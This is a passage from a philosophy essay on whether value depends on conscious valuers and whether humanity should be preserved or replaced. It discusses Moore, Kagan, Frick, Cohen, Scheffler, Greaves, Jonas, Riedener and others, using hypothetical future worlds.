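The writers above make or deny three different claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that nothing is good unless some conscious being exists. The second is that nothing is good unless someone appreciates it, or at least could. The third is that the existence of beings who appreciate things is itself good. The table applies each claim separately and assumes that the being required by the first two must exist in the same future. It also assumes that the mind in W feels content but appreciates nothing.

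| Claim | E | W | Reason to keep valuers in existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness is needed for value | Contains nothing good or bad | Can be good | None so far |
| Appreciation is needed for value | Contains nothing good | Contains nothing good | None so far |
| The existence of appreciators is good | Lacks this good | Lacks this good | Yes |

A hedonist can accept that value requires consciousness but deny that it requires appreciation, because hedonists think contentment is good even if the contented being has no view about anything. In 1903 Moore denied that value requires consciousness, since he thought the unseen world had a little value, but he also held that appreciating beauty is good in itself. So someone can think appreciation is a great good without thinking that all other goods depend on it.

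The claim that nothing can be good or bad without appreciation has trouble with pain. If a world's only inhabitant were a mouse in agony that could feel but could not appreciate anything or care about it as worthwhile, the claim would imply that its agony was not bad. A defender could require appreciation only for goods, but then animal lives before valuers evolved could have contained bad things and never good ones, however pleasant they were. Requiring consciousness instead avoids both results.

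Moore's view of appreciation also doesn't imply that appreciators are good as such. Joshua Shepherd explains that Moore thought evaluative experience, the experience of things as good or bad, had little value by itself but could be part of a highly valuable whole. This is possible because Moore denied that the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. With invented numbers, an unseen sunset and admiration with no worthy object might each be worth 1, while admiring the sunset is worth 100. A future full of appreciators who admire only rubbish would then contain very little value.

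### Moral standing without consciousness

Philosophers also disagree about whether a being must be conscious to matter morally in its own right. Mogensen reports that many think it must be sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. David Chalmers thinks that consciousness may be enough even without such feelings. In *Reality+* (2022), he imagines "Vulcans", beings that think and perceive consciously but never feel pleasure or pain, and he thinks it would be seriously wrong to kill one for convenience.

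Shelly Kagan goes further in *How to Count Animals* (2019), where he describes robots that evolved naturally on another planet. They have families, art and politics, and they make plans and act on them, but they have no experiences. Kagan thinks they would still count morally, and that a visiting scientist should not cut one open over its protests. François Kammerer draws on the philosophy of mind in *Ethics without Sentience* (2022) to argue that if the mind is wholly physical, conscious experience probably has no special moral significance.

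A minority of philosophers think that organisms with no mental lives have moral standing. Mogensen cites Paul Taylor, who held this view about all living things and thought that, from the standpoint of the community of life as a whole, human extinction would probably deserve a hearty "Good riddance!" If Taylor is right, the trees in E matter in their own right, and things can go well or badly for them even though they feel nothing.

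In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an extremely advanced society, full of intricate and intelligent structures, in which no being is conscious or has welfare that matters morally. He called it an uninhabited society and compared it to a Disneyland without children. He arrived at this scenario by considering how competition among digital minds might favour efficient components that feel nothing over minds like ours.

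Bostrom's description rules out any beings whose welfare matters, so Kagan could agree that a society fitting it contains nobody to benefit. He would disagree about which societies fit it. Suppose a society of unconscious machines satisfies preferences that would be worth a million units if unfelt preferences counted. If Kagan is right that they do, the society scores far higher than V. If only felt experience counts, it scores zero, like E, and replacing V with it would lose all of V's value. An intermediate estimate of the machines' welfare would be wrong on both views.

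Kagan's robots seem to be the harder case for those who think value requires consciousness, because the robots resist being cut open and have projects that the scientist would wreck. But they may also mislead, because people normally see protests, plans and family ties in beings that feel, and it takes effort to remember that the robots don't. Derek Shiller (2024) argues in *The value of consciousness as a pivotal question* that the answer matters now because values that people spread today may persist for a very long time and influence which futures their descendants choose to build.

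### Why dependence gives no reason to keep valuers

Suppose that value depends on valuers. Then nothing in E is good or bad. M, the future of human misery, has valuers and is worse than E. Valuers make it possible for things to go either well or badly.

Similarly, keeping promises is good, and people can keep only promises that have been made, but it does not follow that people should make more promises so that they can keep more. Likewise, if goods require valuers, it does not follow that valuers should exist so that there will be goods. This dependence makes valuers a condition for other goods to count, but it does not give valuers' existence additional value or make it wrong to end their existence.

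The simplest way to close the gap is to compare E with the goods that would exist in a future with valuers, such as V. This works well on the total view, but defenders of neutrality deny that the additional good lives make V better. The comparison also gives no special reason against replacing valuers with a merely contented mind that has more welfare.

Theories on which all value is value *for* someone tie value most closely to valuers, yet they can have the most difficulty explaining what is wrong with a world without them. Theunissen holds that activities are good for valuers, that the capacity to value is good because it lets a person live a good life, and that this life is good for the person who lives it. But nobody exists in E to be deprived of such a life. Unless coming into existence can itself benefit a person, as Parfit thought, it is hard to say for whom V is better.

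Kant's idea that human beings are ends in themselves does not show that we should ensure their continued existence either. As Theunissen explains, an end in itself limits what people may do and is not something to bring about. Like Nozick's side constraints, it protects people who exist but doesn't require that others come after them. Kant does make the existence of moral beings the purpose of creation in the *Critique of Judgement*, but this is a stronger claim than that value depends on them, and it rests on his argument about purposes.

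A more direct answer is that appreciation has final value. Moore holds this view in *The Ideal*, where he counts personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty as by far the greatest goods we know. If he is right, E lacks something important even if nobody is there to miss it. This adds to the total view only if appreciation has value beyond its benefit to the person who has it, because an objective list of what is good for people could already include awareness of beauty.

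Moore wanted as much appreciation and affection as possible to exist "at some time". This is a reason to have more of both, but not to insist that valuers must always exist. Ten billion years of appreciation followed by E could be better than a longer history with less appreciation. W might also do very well by this standard if the mind in it loved music deeply. Moore's view therefore supports a weighted consideration in favour of valuers of any kind. Someone who wants a constraint has to explain why losing the last valuers is worse than losing the same amount of appreciation earlier.

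Finally, people's present attachments might give them a reason to keep valuers in existence. Korsgaard holds that something can be good as an end because people take an interest in it, provided that they have sufficient reason to do so. Many people care whether anyone will come after them, and whether someone will still read the books and look after the places they love. They care about this now, so this reason does not presuppose that there will be valuers later. It can also favour V over W, since many people want a future that continues their own history. However, it depends on attachments that people might not have. Maria has none, and a generation that stopped caring about the future would have no such reason to continue, unless humanity is worth preserving whether or not anyone cares about it.

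## Preserving humanity because it is valuable in itself

Johann Frick thinks humanity is worth preserving whether or not anyone cares about it. In *On the survival of humanity*, he contrasts the Argument from Additional Lives with a second argument, which appeals to the value of humanity itself rather than to the number of happy people in the future.

### Frick's Argument from the Final Value of Humanity

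The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity has final value because of its distinctive capacities.
2. The appropriate response to a thing with final value normally includes caring that it continues to exist.
3. Humanity can continue only if new generations replace those who die.
4. So people have a moral reason to ensure that there are new generations.

Mogensen summarizes the capacities that matter as intellectual, affective and ethical. For example, people can work out a proof, grieve for a friend, or keep a promise that has become inconvenient. Frick's idea of humanity is broader than the biological species. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace quotes him as including "our sense of history, cultural traditions, relationships between parents and children". If *Homo sapiens* survived but lost all of these, much of what Frick values would be gone.

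Premise 2 is a claim about what valuing involves. If someone said that she treasures the Welsh language for its own sake but wouldn't mind if nobody spoke it after next year, it would be hard to believe her. Samuel Scheffler similarly finds it hard to see how someone could value things while seeing no reason to keep any of them. The premise needs the word "normally", though, because people can value a firework without wanting it to burn for ever.

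Frick's argument favours a longer history, but not more people alive at once. Suppose humanity could have two billion births a century for a thousand centuries, or twenty billion a century for a hundred centuries. Two trillion people would live in either case. If their lives are equally good, the two histories are equally good on the total view, while Frick's argument gives a reason to prefer the one in which humanity lasts ten times as long. Mogensen thinks this fits what most people want, because they care about humanity continuing long into the future but not about having as many people as possible at any one time. On Frick's argument, population size matters only if it affects survival, for example because a very small population would be easy to wipe out.

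In Frick's argument, the reason to create new people is that they carry humanity on, not that their lives add to a total, so he can combine the argument with the intuition of neutrality. Since he doesn't say how strong this defeasible reason is, the argument doesn't settle how much happiness it would be right to give up for a longer human history.

### Lenman's rhinoceroses and jazz

James Lenman had already questioned this kind of reasoning in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002). It may be good that the history of life includes the white rhinoceros, but it doesn't follow that twice as many rhinos would be better, or that rhinos should last for two million years instead of one. Similarly, a world with some jazz may be better than one with none, but it is not obvious that jazz has to last for any particular length of time. Humanity will end eventually whatever anyone does, and Lenman thinks it is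 hard to say, from a timeless point of view, why it should end later rather than sooner.

Frick can agree with Lenman about numbers, since someone who values the white rhinoceros wants it not to die out but need not want more rhinos than its survival requires. The two disagree about time. Lenman asks which whole history would be best, as if choosing between histories from outside them, whereas Frick asks how people should respond to a valuable thing that already exists and that they could lose.

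The jazz example itself suggests that these are different questions. Few jazz lovers regret that the fourteenth century had no jazz, but most would be sorry if nobody played it in the twenty-fourth. The difference seems to be that jazz now exists, so people can lose it.

This answer gives people who exist alongside humanity a reason to sustain it, but it doesn't let Frick conclude that a universe with a longer human history is better than one with a shorter history. It also leaves open whether to accept a replacement for humanity. A jazz lover might not mind if jazz gave way to better music, and someone might feel the same about humanity and a better successor.

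### Cohen's conservatism about value

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could take its place. He thought a better replacement doesn't fully make up for what it replaces.

Cohen's opponent cares about the value in things but not about the things themselves. Suppose you can either add something worth 5 units, or destroy something worth 5 to make something worth 10. Both choices add 5 units of value overall, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Cohen prefers to add without destroying. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) quotes his example of a person who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. According to Cohen, this person treats the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value".

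Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing beyond the amount of value it has. You can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, as a stranger might value a painting by Fra Angelico, or because of its relation to you, as you might value a worn chair that belonged to your grandmother. If humanity deserves to be valued in the way the painting does, even a visitor from another planet has some reason to want it to survive, whereas if it is more like the chair, only those who stand in the right relation to it have that reason. Frick's argument depends on humanity being like the painting, and Cohen's paper is mostly about cases of that kind.

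The bias has limits, which Bader's (2013) review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's paper, expresses as a formula. Let *x* be the intrinsic value of the existing thing, *y* the intrinsic value of its possible replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight the existing thing gets because it exists. Replacement is right only if *y* − *x* is greater than Δ(*x*), so conservatism in this form is a weighted consideration rather than a constraint. Suppose the existing thing is humanity's future in V, *x* is 900, and Δ(*x*) is 150. A conservative then keeps V when W is worth 1,000, but gives it up once W is worth more than 1,050.

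Bader thinks the extra weight causes trouble because the replacement will also have extra weight once it exists. Suppose a statue is worth 10 with an extra weight of 3, and a new one would be worth 12 with an extra weight of 4.

| When we compare them | Old statue | New statue | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the replacement | 10 + 3 = 13 | 12 | Keep the old one |
| After the replacement | 10 + 3 = 13 | 12 + 4 = 16 | Be glad of the new one |

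The conservative should therefore oppose the replacement beforehand and welcome it afterwards. If the mind in W replaced humanity, a conservative looking back might likewise have no reason to regret it. Bader suggests that existing things have a status that people must respect, rather than extra units of value. This would move conservatism closer to a limit on actions.

Mogensen is less troubled by ranking outcomes. Cohen contrasted his view with value-maximising consequentialism, but Mogensen points out that a ranking of outcomes can give weight to how long valuable things last. The ranking could then favour V, and a consequentialist could be a conservative by maximising according to it.

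### Is the preference just status quo bias?

Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer whatever they already have. In the usual experiment, which Nebel (2015) describes in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, two groups choose from the same list of options, but only one group sees a particular option described as the current arrangement. More people choose that option when it is described this way. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* argues that Cohen's principle merely turns this irrational tendency into a theory.

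Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the Reversal Test to detect the bias. Suppose someone opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence. She then needs to explain why the present level happens to be about right. The costs of making a change, or uncertainty about its effects, might be a good explanation. If she has no such explanation, Bostrom and Ord suspect that she prefers the present level merely because it is the present level.

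Nebel agrees that conservatism favours the status quo but denies that this is always irrational. If conservatism is true, the critic of enhancement can reply that a change in either direction would damage existing ways of life that are worth keeping. This is a reason to oppose the change, though it might not be strong enough to justify doing so. In other cases, the reason would not apply. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost. Nobody has a conservative reason to refuse, because driving on the left has no value of its own.

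Nebel uses the Book of Job to make the preference for existing things look reasonable. Job's children die, and God later gives him ten more, but Job should not regard the new children as making up for the ones he lost. This is clearly right, but it is weak support for Cohen, since a child who dies loses the rest of a life and the parent grieves, while a destroyed statue loses nothing that it could have enjoyed. And if people freely chose to have no descendants, nobody would need to suffer a loss like that of Job's children.

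Nebel shows that evidence of a bias does not refute conservatism, because conservatism would justify some of the preferences attributed to the bias. He does not offer a new argument that conservatism is true. The evidence also makes it harder to rely on intuitions about statues and colleges, since people might have those intuitions even if conservatism were false.

We can apply a version of the Reversal Test to V and W. Suppose the happy mind in W had come first, and someone could replace it with the people of V. Those who still prefer V must have a reason other than conservatism, such as variety or loyalty to their own kind. If they would now keep the mind, they prefer whichever came first. Cohen's principle supports that preference, while a critic would call it status quo bias.

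### When replacement seems right

Some valuable things don't seem to call for preservation. Nebel's examples include a pleasant sensation, which nobody has reason to hold on to if a slightly better one is available, and a sandcastle, which nobody needs to protect from the tide forever. He also imagines a forgery, written by the medieval philosopher Averroes, of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*. The forgery might be valuable for its own sake, but Nebel thinks scholars would have reason to destroy it if that would let them recover the original.

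Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, adds the case of an artist who destroys one painting while making a better one. A country may also have good reason to replace an outdated constitution, even if the old one expresses the nation's ideals. Cohen can accept much of this because his bias was never absolute, but he must then explain which things deserve preservation and why.

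Sass explains how a consequentialist could give one. Historical significance may itself add to a thing's final value, so an old building can be worth more than a convenient new office block. On this account, we keep the old building because it is better, not because we have a bias towards existing things. The same could be true of humanity, which has a history that the mind in W lacks.

Sass separates the two explanations by stipulating that the new building is slightly more valuable even after we count the old one's history. It may still seem right to keep the old building. A consequentialist will answer that people who feel this way still think of the old building as better, despite the stipulation. Sass concludes that value conservatives do better to appeal to respect for a cultural heritage, or to the virtue of having the right connection with it.

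Nebel defends a different version of conservatism. He thinks some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and that we have reason to preserve such a thing when lasting longer would be good *for it*. This explains why we can replace our pleasures with better ones, since we care about pleasure for the sake of the person who feels it, not for the sake of the pleasure. It also explains why a conversation can end too soon but doesn't benefit from being dragged out past its natural end. We have no comparable reason to create a replacement for its own sake because, on Nebel's view, coming into existence cannot be better for a thing than never existing.

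This version would support preserving humanity if humanity itself, as well as its individual members, can fare well or badly. Nebel thinks friendships and ecosystems can. If humanity can too, an early end would presumably be bad for it. Those who think that only sentient beings can benefit will deny this, so they will need another reason to prefer V.

### Scheffler's reasons from attachment

Scheffler's argument starts with what people already care about. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would find this deeply upsetting and would lose interest in many of their projects. A cancer researcher, for example, would find it hard to see the point of looking for a treatment that might take fifty years to develop.

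People who imagine the asteroid may be thinking mainly of loved ones it would kill. Scheffler therefore turns to a second case, based on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. No one dies early, but the people now alive will be the last. If people would still lose confidence in what they do, that confidence seems to depend on the existence of future strangers.

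These are conjectures about how people would react, and some people might react differently. An ageing population with no young workers would also have a grim last few decades, which could explain some of the despair. To test Scheffler's claim, we should imagine that machines look after the last people comfortably. If a composer still cannot see the point of finishing her symphony, she is responding to the absence of later listeners.

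Scheffler later set out four kinds of reason to care about future generations, including *reasons of interest* and *reasons of love*. People have reasons of interest because the value of many of their activities depends on humanity's survival. A historian, for example, hopes to contribute to a discussion that others will carry on. People have reasons of love because many of them love humanity and would be distressed by its end, much as they would be by the loss of a person they loved.

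*Reasons of valuation* come from the other things that people value, such as singing, friendship, jokes and acts of kindness. Valuing these things involves wanting them to continue, and they would disappear along with humanity. *Reasons of reciprocity* arise if the value of our lives depends partly on the existence of future people, whose existence and prospects depend on us. Each side then depends on the other, even though future people cannot do anything for us in the ordinary way.

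Like Cohen, Scheffler thinks people have reason to preserve particular valuable things, but he traces this reason to people's attachments to them. A person can recognise that opera is valuable without valuing it herself. To value something, in Scheffler's sense, she must be emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it and see herself as having reasons to look after it. He thinks such an attachment requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with a replacement that doesn't exist yet. People can therefore be attached to humanity but not to the possible mind in W.

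Nebel objects that we seem to have reason to preserve things nobody is attached to, such as an unappreciated masterpiece or an unvisited patch of wilderness. He also doubts that valuing requires acquaintance, because people value parts of their heritage that vanished long before they were born. If they can become attached to the past by thinking about it, perhaps they can become attached to an imagined future too. Someone who has spent years dreaming of the mind in W might then have an attachment that counts in its favor.

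### What people love when they love humanity

Wallace examines the idea that people love humanity. He argues that the object of this love is a species that has sustained a rich set of cultural and personal meanings over its history, not simply a biological species. If *Homo sapiens* survived for a million years as small groups that had no memory of the past and made no art, little of what Wallace describes would remain.

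The same thought makes Wallace wary of attempts to transform human nature. Many achievements matter partly because of human limits. A marathon would mean little to people who never got tired, and he suggests that if we changed our limits too much, our activities might lose the value they now have. This bears on whether radically altered descendants would continue humanity in the sense that matters to those who love it.

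Wallace also denies that love of humanity gives people a direct concern for each future individual. A person who loves a football club wants it to have players in fifty years' time, but she doesn't yet care about any of those players in particular. This helps to explain why Scheffler's reasons, like Frick's, don't favour ever larger populations. It also means that love of humanity cannot be the only reason to care about future people. If a few million of them suffered terribly while human culture flourished, the humanity we love might still be doing well, and we would need another reason to object to their suffering.

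### Greaves's objection

The philosopher Hilary Greaves agrees that people care about future generations in the ways Scheffler describes, but she doubts that his reasons amount to an alternative to the broadly utilitarian account. If reasons of interest mean that I should protect future people because my own life will then be more worthwhile, they are prudential. Greaves considers it grotesque to give such reasons much weight when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler rejects the prudential reading and says that we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they already matter to us. But Greaves thinks that, on that reading, reasons of interest add nothing to the reasons of love and valuation, or to the ordinary moral case.

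She also thinks that the reasons of love and valuation may be merely descriptive. Pointing out that people love humanity shows that they care about its future, but not why they should. Scheffler replaces the question "Why worry about future generations?" with "Why love humanity?", which is not much easier to answer.

Finally, Scheffler's reasons might be moral ones based on the fact that future people matter, in which case Greaves regards them as part of the broadly utilitarian account. On this account, future people's welfare matters, and decent people recognise this and so come to love humanity and take satisfaction in protecting it. Scheffler complains that utilitarians reduce concern for the future to duty and sympathy. Greaves replies that utilitarians can say a future with flourishing people is much better without saying there is a duty to bring it about, and that they can welcome motives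 other than sympathy.

Scheffler has a good answer to the charge that his reasons are merely descriptive. If you value a friend who is worth valuing, you have reasons to help her that you don't have to help an equally admirable stranger. These are real reasons, even though you would not have them if you had never met her. Love of humanity could give people reasons in the same way, provided that humanity is worth loving, since an attachment to something worthless would not justify much.

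He can also deny that his reasons are the same kind as the utilitarian ones, because they can lead to different choices. The total view recommends W over V. Someone moved by love of humanity and its music has a reason to choose V, even if she accepts that W contains more welfare. If all her reasons came from facts about welfare, it would be hard to explain why she had a reason to choose V.

Greaves's objection is stronger against any claim that attachments show which future is *better*. Reasons of love don't imply that V is a better outcome than W, just as reasons of friendship don't imply that my friend's life is more important than a stranger's. These reasons also don't apply to a generation that lacks the attachment, since Scheffler does not think that everyone must value every valuable thing. Frick's argument would give that generation a reason too, but only if humanity is an appropriate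 thing to preserve.

### Whether humanity deserves to be preserved

Mogensen has doubts about this argument. Cohen wanted to preserve things that are valuable on the whole, and did not think an unjust institution deserves protection just because it has some good features. Humanity has the valuable capacities Frick describes, but people are also capable of great evil and of indifference to it.

Suppose the future contains so much suffering that the total view favours extinction, but not so much that everyone would agree. A conservative might hope that humanity's value could still justify its survival. Mogensen thinks it probably could not, because survival bringing that much suffering would be strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole.

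The inference is open to question, because a thing can be valuable in itself and still have terrible effects, as a magnificent dam might if it flooded inhabited valleys. If most of the suffering fell on other animals, a conservative could say that humanity remained valuable even though its survival did more harm than good. But that harm might still outweigh the reason to preserve humanity. The reply is also less convincing if the suffering comes from human cruelty, because cruelty is evidence about humanity itself.

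Mogensen quotes Nozick, who wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it "would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended". Nozick thought the species that committed it had "lost its worthy status". Mogensen notes that the exact meaning is unclear. On one plausible reading, Nozick is denying that humanity is still something to treasure and preserve, as people might preserve the Grand Canyon, but not that the deaths of all human beings would be terrible.

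It is hard to accept this as a verdict on the whole species. The victims were also part of humanity, as were people who risked their lives to hide them, and nobody born since took part. But if defenders of Frick's argument count the achievements of a few great scientists and artists towards humanity's value, it seems they should also count the perpetrators' crimes against it.

Conservatism itself supplies another objection. Many environmental philosophers think species and ecosystems have value of their own, and conservatism is a natural way to explain why we should protect the ones that exist. But Mogensen cites evidence that over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have gone extinct at rates at least as high as those behind the five great mass extinctions. Losses on a similar scale could follow in as little as three hundred years. He observes that writers on artificial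 intelligence worry about humanity becoming as vulnerable to machines as other living things already are to us.

Some biologists take a more hopeful view of mass extinctions because new forms of life tend to follow them. Tropical rainforests as we know them arose after the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and new plant species are now appearing unusually fast. This cannot reassure a conservative, who holds that new species don't make up for the loss of old ones. Anyone who says they do has given up the principle that was supposed to protect humanity from being replaced by W.

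A conservative who values both humanity and other species should first want people to stop destroying other species, which does not require human extinction. If people won't stop, preserving one valuable thing, humanity, would mean losing a great many others, and a conservative would have reasons on both sides. A conservative who still favours humanity has to argue that its capacities make it more worth keeping than all the species it would destroy.

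## Duties to keep humanity going and to finish its work

A conservative has to show that humanity is worth keeping. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people have a duty to keep humanity going whatever it is like, even if immorality persistently outweighed morality. Other philosophers base the case for survival on what people owe to earlier generations, or on humanity's unfinished work.

### Jonas's imperative

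Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argued that modern technology had created a duty that had been unnecessary in earlier ethics. Older moral codes covered how people should treat their contemporaries and rested on the assumption that there would always be people. Once humans could end their own history, they had to take responsibility for humanity's continued existence.

He worded the new duty in four ways. People should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Put negatively, those effects should not destroy the future possibility of such life. He put it more simply as "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". In the most general version, people should include "the future wholeness of Man" among the objects of their will.

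These wordings are not quite equivalent. People who let a disease that nobody caused wipe out humanity have arguably not broken the negative version, but they have hardly willed humanity's future wholeness. Jonas also writes of an obligation to *ensure* that there are candidates for a moral order, so he probably meant that people must prevent extinction as well as avoid causing it. He worried that drugs and brain stimulation could turn responsible people into "programmed behavior systems", and a population like that might not count as "genuine" human life.

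In his later book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas says people must never gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*). Suppose a project has a 99% chance of raising V's welfare from 900 to 9,000 and a 1% chance of ending humanity, with no welfare afterwards. Expected welfare rises to 8,910, so someone who maximises expected total welfare would go ahead, but Jonas would refuse. However, many large projects carry some tiny risk of ending humanity, so the rule needs a way to decide which risks count.

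Of the views considered so far, this one comes closest to a true constraint. Jonas says humanity ought to go on "regardless of the distribution of happiness or unhappiness", even if unhappiness always predominates. He therefore seems committed to preferring M, the future of human misery, to the empty world E, unless misery on that scale would stop the lives in M from being genuinely human. Fanciullo would call this extreme, and Jonas needs a strong argument for it.

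### Must there be responsible beings?

Jonas does not think the argument can come from Kant's ethics. Kant asked whether everyone could act on a given principle without contradiction, and Jonas points out that there is nothing contradictory in the thought of humanity coming to an end. His own argument starts from responsibility. As an essay in Philosophy World Democracy presents it, anyone who bears responsibility must make it possible for others to bear it in future, so that it does not disappear from the world. The reasoning can be set out as follows:

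1. Human beings are capable of responsibility.
2. Responsibility can exist only while there are beings capable of it.
3. Responsibility ought not to disappear from the world.
4. So those who are now capable of it ought to ensure that others like them will exist.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 3, which does not follow from the other two. Jonas calls the existence of people "the very premise of all obligation", but this does not show that there ought to be obligations, just as the value of keeping promises does not show that people should make more of them. If humanity ended, there would be no responsibilities left to neglect.

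Jonas could reply that responsibility is good in itself. This is plausible, but it replaces the argument with a claim about value, much like Moore's claim about appreciation. We would then have to ask how good responsibility is, and whether enough misery could outweigh it. The claim also wouldn't favour human beings in particular. If the mind in W could take responsibility for things, responsibility would survive there without us.

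A more modest version of the argument works, because some of the responsibilities people have now will outlast them. A generation that leaves behind radioactive waste, or animals that cannot live without care, has a reason to want competent successors. But this reason lasts only as long as the waste is dangerous or the animals need care, and any reliable guardian would do.

Jonas admitted in 1972 that he was stuck on how to ground the duty. He thought its ultimate basis could "only be metaphysical", but that modern science had undermined the idea that nature contains any norms. He wondered whether an ethics equal to our powers was possible without the category of the sacred, whose "unqualified veto" does not depend on calculating consequences.

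### Riedener's Thomist case

Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, considers what a religious ethics would imply, starting from the work of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. He concentrates on cases in which humans wipe themselves out before any other intelligence has replaced them.

Aquinas believed that people can recognise God's plan for them in their natural inclinations, which include having and raising children. The duty to do so falls on humanity as a group, so some people may remain celibate. If humanity destroyed itself, it would fail as a group in every part of its purpose and could not try again.

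Riedener's next argument concerns pride. Aquinas considered it the gravest sin to reach for powers that belong to God, such as decisions about life and death. People who died out because they couldn't control their own weapons or machines would have overestimated their mastery and prevented an enormous number of lives. Finally, Aquinas held that human beings are the only bodily creatures God made in his image, so for him a flourishing society differs in kind from a world whose sole inhabitant is a lizard enjoying the sun, while for a utilitarian the two differ only in degree.

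Riedener concludes that avoiding self-inflicted extinction is a perfect negative duty, like the duty not to kill through carelessness. On this view, people cannot make up for neglecting the duty by giving more to the poor, and it is just as strong when the disaster may be centuries away. It also does not override other prohibitions, so nobody may kill an innocent scientist to make extinction less likely.

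This limit on actions is less strict than it sounds, because it involves some weighing. Aquinas allowed people to cause harm that they foresee but do not intend, if the good they aim at is proportionate and they have no safer way to achieve it. In Riedener's example, a driver who speeds through a crosswalk to be on time for a faculty meeting fails this test. If a technology offered a huge benefit that people could get in no other way, the same test might permit a small risk of extinction, whereas Jonas's rule against gambling would not.

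Riedener thinks people can accept the core of his case without believing in God. That core combines the idea that humanity has special value with a perfectionist view that human beings should fulfil their role and accept its limits. It could appeal to someone who rejects the total view, since it doesn't depend on whether extra happy lives make the world better.

Some of these arguments are more plausible than others without their religious basis. If people's natural inclinations do not come from God, it is unclear why people should follow them, especially as aggression seems natural too. The claim about humanity's special value resembles Frick's and raises the same doubts about whether humanity deserves that status. The argument from humility remains the most plausible, because one need not be religious to condemn reckless overconfidence. However, it applies mainly to blundering into extinction,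 since a generation that thought carefully and freely decided to have no children would not be reckless. Riedener could say that preventing lives is itself presumptuous, but he recognises that the Catholic Church has used the same reasoning against contraception.

### Debts to people who made sacrifices

If everyone freely decides to have no children, it is also hard to say who has been wronged. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) takes a contractualist approach, judging acts by principles that no one could reasonably reject. She argues that extinction can be wrong because existing people suffer pain, early death or psychological trauma, but not because future people are never born or because rational life and civilisation are lost. On this view, a painless extinction that everyone welcomed would seem to wrong nobody.

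Kaczmarek and Beard (2019) argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that human extinction would wrong the dead. They reason that earlier generations sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, and that extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard's main example, which they repeat in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, is about Jeff, who needs a liver transplant. A stranger, Michael, gives him part of his liver, although this will shorten Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later.

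Most people would say that Jeff has wronged Michael. Kaczmarek and Beard generalise that if someone goes beyond the call of duty, at great personal cost, reasonably believing that this will enable another person to achieve a greater good, the other person wrongs them by failing to promote that good.

In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also denies that the living betray anyone's trust, since trust requires an agreement and nobody can make one with the dead. If I give my neighbours a million dollars hoping they will start a college fund for their children, they don't betray me by renovating their kitchen instead.

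Kaczmarek and Beard think the neighbours do betray a kind of trust, but may be justified in betraying it. Even without an agreement, a giver expects the recipients to respond to the moral reasons that the sacrifice creates. The strength of the resulting obligation depends partly on how much more worthwhile the recipients could make the sacrifice, and partly on how much of a burden this would be for them. Kaczmarek and Beard also reject any sharp line between worthwhile and wasted sacrifices, because a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile.

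Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes people benefit from being brought into existence. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that they assume this, but deny that they treat it as a reason to create people. The reason they give for creating people is to avoid wronging those who made the sacrifices. They add that many people are grateful to those who prevented a nuclear war during the Cold War, even though these people would never have been born otherwise. This gratitude makes sense if existing can be good for someone without being better than never existing.

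That reply seems adequate, but the example of Jeff may exaggerate how much the living owe, because Jeff wastes Michael's gift almost at once. By contrast, if a woman dies in a war so that her grandchildren can live in freedom, and they do, she got what she died for, even if their descendants choose centuries later to have no children. Her sacrifice might have done even more good if humanity had continued, but the same is true of almost any successful sacrifice.

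There are also limits on how much sacrifice such a duty can require. Kaczmarek and Beard agree that a past sacrifice cannot oblige anyone to make a greater one, so a generation could refuse to have children if doing so would be a crushing burden. And if the aim is to get as much good as possible from what earlier people gave, whatever they hoped for, it is not obvious that V would serve that aim better than W, which has more welfare.

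### Bennett's unfinished story

Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) develops a view based on humanity's past but not on debts. The view began with the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wrote in 1978 that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon". Bennett found human history exciting and thought some of its long-term endeavours were still incomplete. He denied that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them, and ultimately regarded his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference. Knutzen looks for a reason that other people should accept too.

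Suppose human culture stopped developing, and people kept the same songs, customs and scientific theories for a million years. Scheffler's concern for preserving what people value would give little reason to object. Knutzen thinks such a future would lack something important, because he values development as well as preservation.

Knutzen's main example is science, which has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, that people can get closer to. He assumes that art has no such goal, so people cannot complete it, though it can be good for them to go on making it. He calls the value of continuing an activity "perpetuation-value" and the value of getting closer to completing it "progress-value". People who are partway through a task have reason to finish it only if the goal is worth reaching, just as a climber has reason to go on to the summit only if getting there would be worthwhile.

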